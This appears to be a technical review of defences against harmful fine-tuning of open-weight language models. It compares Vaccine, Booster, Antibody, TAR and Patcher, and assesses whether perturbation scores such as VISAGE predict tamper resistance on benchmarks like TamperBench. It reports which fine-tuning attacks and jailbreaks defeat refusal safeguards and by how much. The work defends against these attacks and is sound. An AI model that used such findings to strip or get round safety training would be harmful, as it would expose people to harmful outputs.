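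Of the studies that perturb the weights when computing the safeguard's own loss, this one gives the best evidence that such training causes resistance to fine-tuning, because it tested the models with fine-tuning. The result may not apply to refusals, because unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a refusing model still has.

### Lowering the loss on harmful answers

Another group of defences simulates the attacker's fine-tuning step, which lowers the loss on harmful answers, and trains the model so that the step lowers this loss only slightly. Unlike Vaccine, these defences need examples of compliance with harmful requests.

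The choice of loss matters because the model's confidence affects how flat each loss is. Suppose a model complies with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z depends on the weights. The loss on a refusal is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to z is p. The loss on a harmful answer is −log p, and its slope has size 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the refusal loss has a slope of 0.01 and the harmful loss has a slope of size 0.99, so making refusals more confident flattens the refusal loss but leaves the harmful loss steep. To flatten the harmful loss while the model still refuses, training has to make z less sensitive to the weights, which is closer to what tamper resistance requires.

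Booster, a defence published in 2025, adds a penalty to the usual safety loss:

L_align(θ) + λ (L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − ε g/‖g‖)), with g = ∇L_harm(θ)

The part in brackets is how much one harmful step of length ε lowers the harmful loss. For small ε it is about ε‖g‖, so the penalty mainly shrinks the harmful gradient. The program computes g at the current weights and a second gradient g̃ after the simulated step. It then restores the weights and updates them with

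g_safe + λ (g − g̃)

where g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss. A model could also make the penalty small by already complying, since the harmful loss would then have little room to fall. The safety loss prevents that.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, describe the same penalty as the sharpness of the harmful loss. Their version adjusts λ at every step, adding only as much of the penalty's gradient as they need for sharpness to fall at a chosen rate. With a constant λ, the update is the same as Booster's. They also train the model to refuse from the weights it reaches after the simulated harmful step, using the loss

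L_refusal(θ − ρ g/‖g‖)

The rest of the defence operates during fine-tuning. For each of the user's examples, the program compares the model's probability of giving the example's answer with its probability of giving a standard refusal. If the refusal is more probable, the example counts for less in training. This can work for a company that runs fine-tuning as a service, but anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can leave it out.

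Their main tests used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on data that was one-fifth harmful. Fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs on the first three tasks in the table and 100 on the last. The table reports ASR as the percentage of answers to 699 harmful prompts that a moderation model flagged.

| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics | General instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
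| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 33.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 | 40.9 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 19.0 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 7.0 |

Vaccine gave no protection in these tests, although its original paper reported that it did. The researchers were testing it as a rival to their own method, so they may not have found its best settings. But Vaccine also did worse than ordinary safety training on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Booster more than halved the attack success rate on the three narrow tasks but barely helped on general instructions, where fine-tuning lasted longest.

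Antibody's low ASR depends on its control of fine-tuning. On school mathematics, the flatness penalty alone reduced the ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the examples during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%. The 13.0% figure is the most relevant to open-weight models. Booster, which keeps λ constant, had a lower ASR of 9.1%, so adjusting λ was not obviously an improvement.

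Nguyen and colleagues expect flatness to help because it makes the harmful gradients negligible when fine-tuning starts, but they acknowledge that small gradients can still add up over many updates. In their tests, Booster's ASR rose significantly as fine-tuning lengthened from 10 to 100 epochs, and rose quickly with the learning rate. When the proportion of harmful examples increased from 5% to 25%, the ASR rose from 1.8% to 13.5% for Booster and from 10.7% to 27.9% for ordinary safety training.

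*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine and Booster in one training step. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the hybrid refused two of ten harmful prompts, Vaccine alone refused three and Booster alone refused five. The hybrid's answers had the lowest average score from a moderation service (lower is safer), at 0.315 against 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster. In a second run with the same settings, however, the hybrid refused four prompts. The study used only ten prompts and had no undefended model for comparison, so it can't establish whether the combination works. The researchers present the apparent trade-off between safer content and more refusals only as an observed pattern.

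### Simulating a whole fine-tuning run

A single gradient step misses the bending of the path that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes. In the two-weight example, the fine-tuning loss is −b − bs and safety falls by 50s². Ten gradient steps from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 take the model to b = 1.12 and s = 0.47, where safety has fallen by about 11. One step of the same total length changes only b and leaves safety unchanged, so a defence that simulates that one step would never move the model in the harmful direction.

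Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate several steps. Their method, TAR, solves

min_θ λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning run, L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived, and L_retain is low if the model has kept its ordinary abilities. The training works as follows:

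1. The developers give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The program picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes a copy of the model with it for several steps.
3. It computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, repeats this for other attacks and averages the results.
4. It adds a gradient that preserves ordinary abilities and applies the sum to the weights from before the attack.

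Like AWP, the method computes the gradient at the altered weights and applies it to the original ones. This is an approximation because it leaves out how changing the original weights would change the path of the attack.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. An earlier approach rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's loss high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on a safeguard against dangerous knowledge, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell quickly, so the model had learned to resist only the start of an attack. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead eventually stalled the simulated attack from start to finish. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

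"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that vary in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Many of these attacks were not simulated in training, and some were added after they broke earlier versions of the method. The paper reports that the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and were far more tamper-resistant than 12 alternatives with similar general ability. That comparison used questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, so it measured whether restricted knowledge stayed inaccessible, not whether the model refused.

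TAR runs a new simulated attack for each update, so longer attacks quickly become expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces this cost by reusing each attack. Its method, Patcher, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total weight change δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps with the loss

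α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on refusals and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to refuse both with and without the attack's weight change. After 15 rounds, the program has run 4,500 attack steps. A new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million. Patcher took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the attack and defence running in parallel on separate processors.

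The paper supports longer simulations with a bound on the relative error of the training gradient, compared with the gradient that would best preserve refusals after the real attack:

error ≤ η (M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)) + smaller terms

η is the learning rate, T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. The second part shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first part remains even when the lengths match, because the method ignores how the starting weights affect the attack's path.

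In the paper's main test, η is 0.00001 and T_test is 2,000, so the first part of the bound is 0.02 M₋. If M₋ is above 50, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees that a training step helps. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the same data as the real attack, but the experiments used AdamW and different data.

The experiments are better evidence. Patcher did not provide a robust defence with only 50 simulated steps. Its protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and little after that. Reusing each attack for longer saved computation but weakened the defence. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% when each attack was reused for 200 defence steps, 11.0% at 500 and 18.2% at 1,000, the setting used for the paper's main results.

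The main test was full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The table shows the ASR on 250 AdvBench prompts, averaged over five seeds. The simulated attacks in Patcher's training used different examples from the first of the three collections.

| Defence | Harmful data from the first collection | From a second collection | From a third collection |
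|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| Patcher | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Booster, which simulates one step, did no better than ordinary safety training. It had worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on narrow tasks, but those used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. TAR did worst despite simulating several steps, so a longer simulation isn't enough by itself. The Patcher team chose the settings for all the rival methods, and a small model may not suit TAR. Still, TAR resisted fine-tuning far less than Tamirisa and colleagues reported.

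Some of Patcher's benefit may come from stronger refusals in general, since it also lowered the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak method that doesn't change the weights, from 53.5% to 15.0%. GCG instead searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. But the training also clearly changed how the model responded to fine-tuning. As the rounds went on, the refusal loss rose more slowly during the simulated attacks, each of which used new random samples of harmful data.

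The protection depended heavily on the attacker's data. With harmful examples from the third collection, the attack on Patcher succeeded 71.4% of the time on AdvBench. This differed from the rate after ordinary safety training by 4.7 points, less than the variation between seeds. On two other sets of harmful prompts, some protection remained, as the same attack succeeded 15.7% and 57.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% and 71.1% after ordinary training. Patcher also became less effective as the fine-tuning data set grew. The paper suggests that fine-tuning follows more varied paths with larger data sets, and that simulating more than 300 steps helps little because differences between the training and test data make the simulated and real attacks diverge.

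## Whether perturbation scores predict resistance to deliberate safety removal

Peng and colleagues designed VISAGE, their score for tolerance of random weight noise, to estimate in advance how risky it is to fine-tune a model. This works only if models with higher scores keep more of their refusals under real attacks. The direct evidence for that comes from two models, and there is little sign of it in larger studies of tampering.

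### The original test

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

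Llama-2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower ASR after every run, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk. But with only two models, a score unrelated to fine-tuning would rank them correctly half the time. Using three amounts of data doesn't provide three separate tests, because each compares the same two models.

The ASR before fine-tuning also ranks the two models correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the noise adds any information. Measuring that ASR takes one pass through the prompts, whereas VISAGE requires running the same prompts on 60 altered copies of the model.

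The gaps are also small. After ten examples, the models differ by 4.0 points, and with 520 prompts the standard error of that difference is about two points, not including variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that changing the random seed shifted harmful compliance by a median of five points after harmless fine-tuning. The shift may be smaller when nearly every harmful request succeeds, but Peng and colleagues give only one figure for each amount of data, so their results can't be used to check this. After 100 examples the gap is 1.3 points, and on the shorter list of 80 prompts it is zero because both models complied with every request.

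The fine-tuning data mattered far more than the choice of model. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the ASR was 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Adding the safe examples lowered the ASR by about 95 percentage points, while switching from Vicuna to Llama-2 lowered it by at most four. Peng and colleagues consider it a strength of VISAGE that it assumes nothing about the fine-tuning data, but this also means the score leaves out the largest influence on the ASR.

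VISAGE samples only random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to the path a model's weights take during fine-tuning. The VISAGE paper gives this as the reason for plotting its fine-tuning runs along the straight line from the original weights to the final ones, rather than along random directions. The score can therefore predict damage from fine-tuning only if models that tolerate random changes also tend to tolerate the changes that training makes, and comparing two models can't establish that.

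### VISAGE scores of models that are already fine-tuned

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) reports VISAGE scores for four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all fine-tuned with LoRA on Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions. One version had no protection, and the other three each used a different method. Vaccine, applied before fine-tuning, trains a model to refuse while its activations are shifted. SaLoRA, applied during fine-tuning, uses a fixed module to keep new training away from the features that safety depends on. The paper's own method, applied after fine-tuning, raises the loss on harmful text through weight changes that barely affect the loss on ordinary text.

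They tested each version on 382 AdvBench prompts and then computed its VISAGE score. The last column of the table is an added calculation, the VISAGE score divided by the safety margin without noise (100 minus the percentage of harmful answers).

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | VISAGE | VISAGE as a share of the margin without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 24.7% | 21.1 | 28% |
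| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 | 36% |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 | 33% |
| Restoration by Bach and colleagues | 1.5% | 56.1 | 57% |

VISAGE ranks the four versions in the same order as their rates of harmful answers, but Bach and colleagues scored the models after the fine-tuning had already weakened their safety, so the match doesn't show that VISAGE can predict the damage. The two columns also partly measure the same thing, because VISAGE averages over small weight changes as well as large ones, so a model that already complies with a quarter of harmful requests starts with a lower score.

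The last column roughly corrects for this, and the agreement is no longer perfect. SaLoRA drops below Vaccine, although it gave less than a fifth as many harmful answers. The raw scores also don't change in proportion to the harmful answers. From Vaccine to SaLoRA, harmful answers fall by 16 points and VISAGE rises by only 3. VISAGE then rises by 24 from SaLoRA to the restored model, although harmful answers fall by only about two points, within the sampling error.

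Bach and colleagues conclude that their restored model is more robust to both noise and further adaptation, but they tested only noise. To test whether perturbation scores predict robustness to adaptation, they would need to fine-tune all four versions again on the same data and check whether the model with a score of 56.1 kept the most refusals.

Another result from Bach and colleagues shows that measuring the loss can miss a failure to refuse. They computed the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.994, compared with 0.014 on examples from Dolly. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety mechanisms largely intact but makes them less influential. Yet the same model's share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 24.7%, even though the pattern of losses on harmful instructions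 barely changed.

### TamperBench as a yardstick

A predictor needs something to predict, and for deliberate removal the broadest measurement so far is TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including several with built-in defences:

- Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, either with LoRA or by training all the weights. They stand for accidental damage.
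- Two fine-tune it on harmful answers, again with LoRA or with all the weights.
- One uses harmful answers in French, because earlier work had found that an attack in one language can weaken refusals in others.
- Three combine harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts.
- One changes the model's internal inputs while it answers.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle under tampering that leaves the weights unchanged. Because the weights don't change, no test of them can detect this kind of tampering.

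For each of nine kinds of fine-tuning, a program tries 40 combinations of training settings on every model and keeps the most harmful version that loses no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without this search, badly chosen settings would make a fragile model look robust. A model's worst-case score is its highest harmfulness score across the nine kinds.

All 21 worst-case scores were above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored almost the same, from 0.86 to 0.90. These scores are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, since more data can strengthen an attack. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best StrongREJECT scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The lowest worst-case score was also lower, at about 0.68, in an earlier version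 of the benchmark, which used jailbreak-tuning data that was only 2% harmful. The later version trains on harmful examples alone, since someone who holds the weights has no reason to hide harmful examples among harmless ones.

Tests of harmful behaviour also agree only partly with one another. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found that the change in the StrongREJECT score had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with the changes on three other tests. Even a perturbation score that perfectly predicted the StrongREJECT change would predict the others only moderately well, so any claim that such a score predicts tamper resistance should specify the test.

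### Setting the two kinds of score side by side

The noise tests and TamperBench have three model families in common. The table groups the closest matches. Its VISAGE scores are those measured without a system prompt, since an attacker could delete one. The tampering scores come from the earlier version of TamperBench, for which Hossain and colleagues report each model's scores separately.

| Family | VISAGE, no system prompt | Safety basin compared with the one for general knowledge | Worst-case StrongREJECT score |
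|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81.10 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | about as wide (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.88 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) |
| Mistral | 64.90 (7B-Instruct-v0.2), 20.78 (7B-Instruct-v0.1) | much narrower (8B) | 0.89 (7B-Instruct) |
| Qwen | no score | about as wide (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.87 (Qwen3-8B) |

Mistral stands out in both noise tests, and Chen and colleagues suggested that its narrow safety basin might make it lose its safety more easily during fine-tuning. But after the strongest attack on each family, the three families' scores are within 0.02 of one another.

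Apart from the basin column, only the Llama-3 row compares the same model throughout. The Mistral and Qwen rows mix model generations, and a developer can change its safety training between releases. The two Mistral versions in the table differ by 44 VISAGE points, which is more than the difference between Mistral v0.2 and Llama-3.

The starting points differ too. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.65 before any tampering, whereas Mistral v0.2, with its default system prompt, complied with only 1.15% of AdvBench prompts in Peng and colleagues' test. Mistral's refusals may well be weaker to begin with, as the noise tests suggest. VISAGE would then measure how safe a model is now rather than how hard its safeguards are to remove.

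A ceiling effect also partly explains why the worst-case scores are nearly equal. If every model ends up at about 0.88, there are hardly any differences for a score to predict. VISAGE could still predict how fast refusals fail or how many attacks an attacker would have to try. Hossain and colleagues report the average score across all the malicious kinds of tampering, which is a partial check on the second possibility. It was 0.77 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, and they aren't sure that differences of this size are statistically significant.

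The models differed more after harmless fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the Llama-3-8B variants. A perturbation score might predict this difference, but the basins Chen and colleagues measured on other versions of Llama and Qwen showed no sign of it.

A comparison between base models and their safety-trained versions is stronger evidence against prediction. A base model that refuses few harmful requests should have a low VISAGE score, because it has little safety margin to average. Its safety-trained version should score much higher. After malicious tampering, however, the Llama-3-8B base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both refused 10% of harmful requests on average, even though the instruct version's refusals had been more dependable before the attacks. The instruct version had the higher StrongREJECT score because its harmful answers were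 slightly more specific and convincing.

The Qwen3 results are mixed. The post-trained 8B model averaged 0.74, against 0.83 for its base model. According to the later version of the benchmark, most of this difference came from less detailed and less convincing answers, since the two models refused at similar rates, 11% and 10%. The post-trained 4B model refused somewhat more often than its base model, 15% against 9%.

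Scoring all 21 models with VISAGE would settle much of this. At 4,800 answers per model, it would take about 100,000 answers, which is much less work than the tampering itself. With 21 models, the rank correlation between VISAGE scores and tampering results would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance. It would also have to exceed the correlation between tampering results and the plain ASR before tampering, or adding noise to the weights would again have failed to improve the prediction.

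### Larger models

Both noise studies found wider safety basins in larger models, and Chen and colleagues expect this to make fine-tuning safer. However, Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model. If basin width predicted resistance to deliberate removal, the larger model should have scored lower.

The 0.83 figure is below the 0.86 to 0.90 range for undefended models of that size, so this comparison probably used fewer attacks or a different scorer than the main results. It also covers only one pair of models, and neither noise study tested Llama-3-70B.

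The larger model's higher score may also reflect better answers rather than fewer refusals. Among Qwen3 base models, the average score after malicious tampering was 0.76 with 0.6 billion weights and 0.84 with 8 billion, but the refusal rates were similar, at 12% and 10%, and the smaller model gave worse answers.

The evidence on size therefore shows that a developer can't treat a wide basin as protection, though it doesn't prove that wide basins make refusals easier to remove. A larger model may tolerate more random noise and still be more dangerous after tampering, because the attacker gets a more capable model.

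### How perturbation-trained defences fared in other hands

Models trained to withstand perturbations provide another test of whether perturbation scores predict resistance to deliberate safety removal. If tolerance of perturbations protects refusals, they should resist attacks by other researchers better than undefended models do.

Vaccine gave some protection in Bach and colleagues' main safety test, which measured harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning on Dolly. It reduced harmful answers from 25.5% to 21.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 19.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to 16.7% in Llama-2-7B. Each difference is small for 382 prompts, but the rate fell in all three models. Accuracy on school mathematics was much lower with Vaccine than without it in the Llama-3.1 model (39.5% against 72.4%), but higher with Vaccine in the Qwen model.

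Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine, the version that saves memory by perturbing only selected layers. It lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama-3-8B models from about 40% to about 8%, and tampering still defeated their refusals. The questions have ten options, so 8% is no better than guessing. The models often copied one of the worked examples in the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Without worked examples, they refused too often and got most of the remaining questions wrong. Hossain and colleagues note that the original study measured ordinary ability only after fine-tuning on a task, so T-Vaccine's designers may not have intended the model to perform well before then.

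This failure also shows a weakness in the capability limit. A tenth of 8% is less than one percentage point, so a tampered T-Vaccine model passes if it scores about 7%, which requires no knowledge. If a defence has already damaged a model, the limit doesn't guarantee that the model will be useful after a successful attack.

Two other defences perturb activations during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful shifts in the activations and trains the model to withstand them, while ReFAT simulates the removal of the internal direction on which refusals depend. Hossain and colleagues found that models trained with either method refused roughly 9% to 13% of the time after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Any tolerance of shifted activations they gained did not keep them refusing after an attack on the weights.

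Booster penalises the progress that one step of harmful fine-tuning would make. Strong attacks defeated it too, but against a weakened attack it cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. In a check on Llama-2-7B, it lowered the score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. These results suggest that Booster protects only against attacks not much stronger than the one it simulates.

The 0.07 figure is probably somewhat favourable to Booster. Hossain and colleagues compared 30 sets of training options for the defence by their scores under the weakened attack. They had tuned that attack on the undefended model, so an attacker who retuned it for the defended one might do better. Still, Booster appears to nearly solve the problem under the weak attack and to do nothing under the strong ones, so a study that used only one or the other would be misleading.

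TAR, which simulates whole fine-tuning runs, kept more refusals after malicious tampering than the other defended models, refusing 38% of the time. Its average score on StrongREJECT, a second automatic scorer, was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But the released TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other released defences scored at least 40%. It left out the letter of its chosen option in 22% of its answers. When a judge model read the answers for their meaning, the score rose only to 24%, so the missing letters explained only a small part of the loss.

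### Measuring resistance along the whole fine-tuning run

TamperBench records where each attack ends up. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that a model that holds out for 400 training steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both finish in the same state. Their benchmark tests a model before fine-tuning and after every 100 steps, up to step 500. At each step t it calculates

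TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The product is low if either factor is low, so a model gets little credit for staying safe by becoming useless. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

The published TRI values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must also divide the area by the length of the run, which makes it an average of the product.

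| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.212 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.194 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link between a model's TRI and its number of weights. Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 model, and Phi-3-mini scored higher than every model with eight billion weights. This result, too, does not support the idea that the wider basins of larger models make them harder to tamper with.

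The TRI measures hazardous knowledge, however, and a model can know the answer to a biology question and still refuse a harmful request. The score also depends on how much a model knows before fine-tuning, not only on how much fine-tuning changes that knowledge. Suppose a model answers 70% of the hazardous questions and 65% of the general ones correctly. If fine-tuning has no effect, its score is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 at every step. A model that knows less biology would get a higher TRI without resisting fine-tuning. Most of the models in the table had never had hazardous knowledge removed, so the attack had little to restore.

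Guessing complicates the ranking further. On questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% right, which gives it a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, nearly the same as Llama-3.2-1B. TAR scored lower, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. It answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions and 14% of the capability questions correctly, both well below the level of guessing. This is probably because the model often failed to give a valid answer, as Hossain and colleagues observed, and the benchmark counts an invalid answer to a hazardous question as safe.

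Small differences in the TRI mean little. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per training step, changed the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.314 to 0.292. That change is more than four times the LAT model's lead over the undefended one, and those two models are built on different versions of Llama. Each test also has only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The order of the top and bottom models is more reliable, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found it stable across four kinds of training data. However, they used the same learning rate throughout, whereas the 40-trial searches in TamperBench adapt the settings to each model.

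Measuring refusals repeatedly during fine-tuning would test VISAGE better than comparing final states. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2's advantage over Vicuna was largest after ten harmful examples and had mostly disappeared after 100. If tolerance of noise predicts anything about deliberate removal, it probably predicts how quickly refusals fail at the start. To test this, researchers would have to count refusals every few steps in many models with known VISAGE scores, using attacks tuned to each model.
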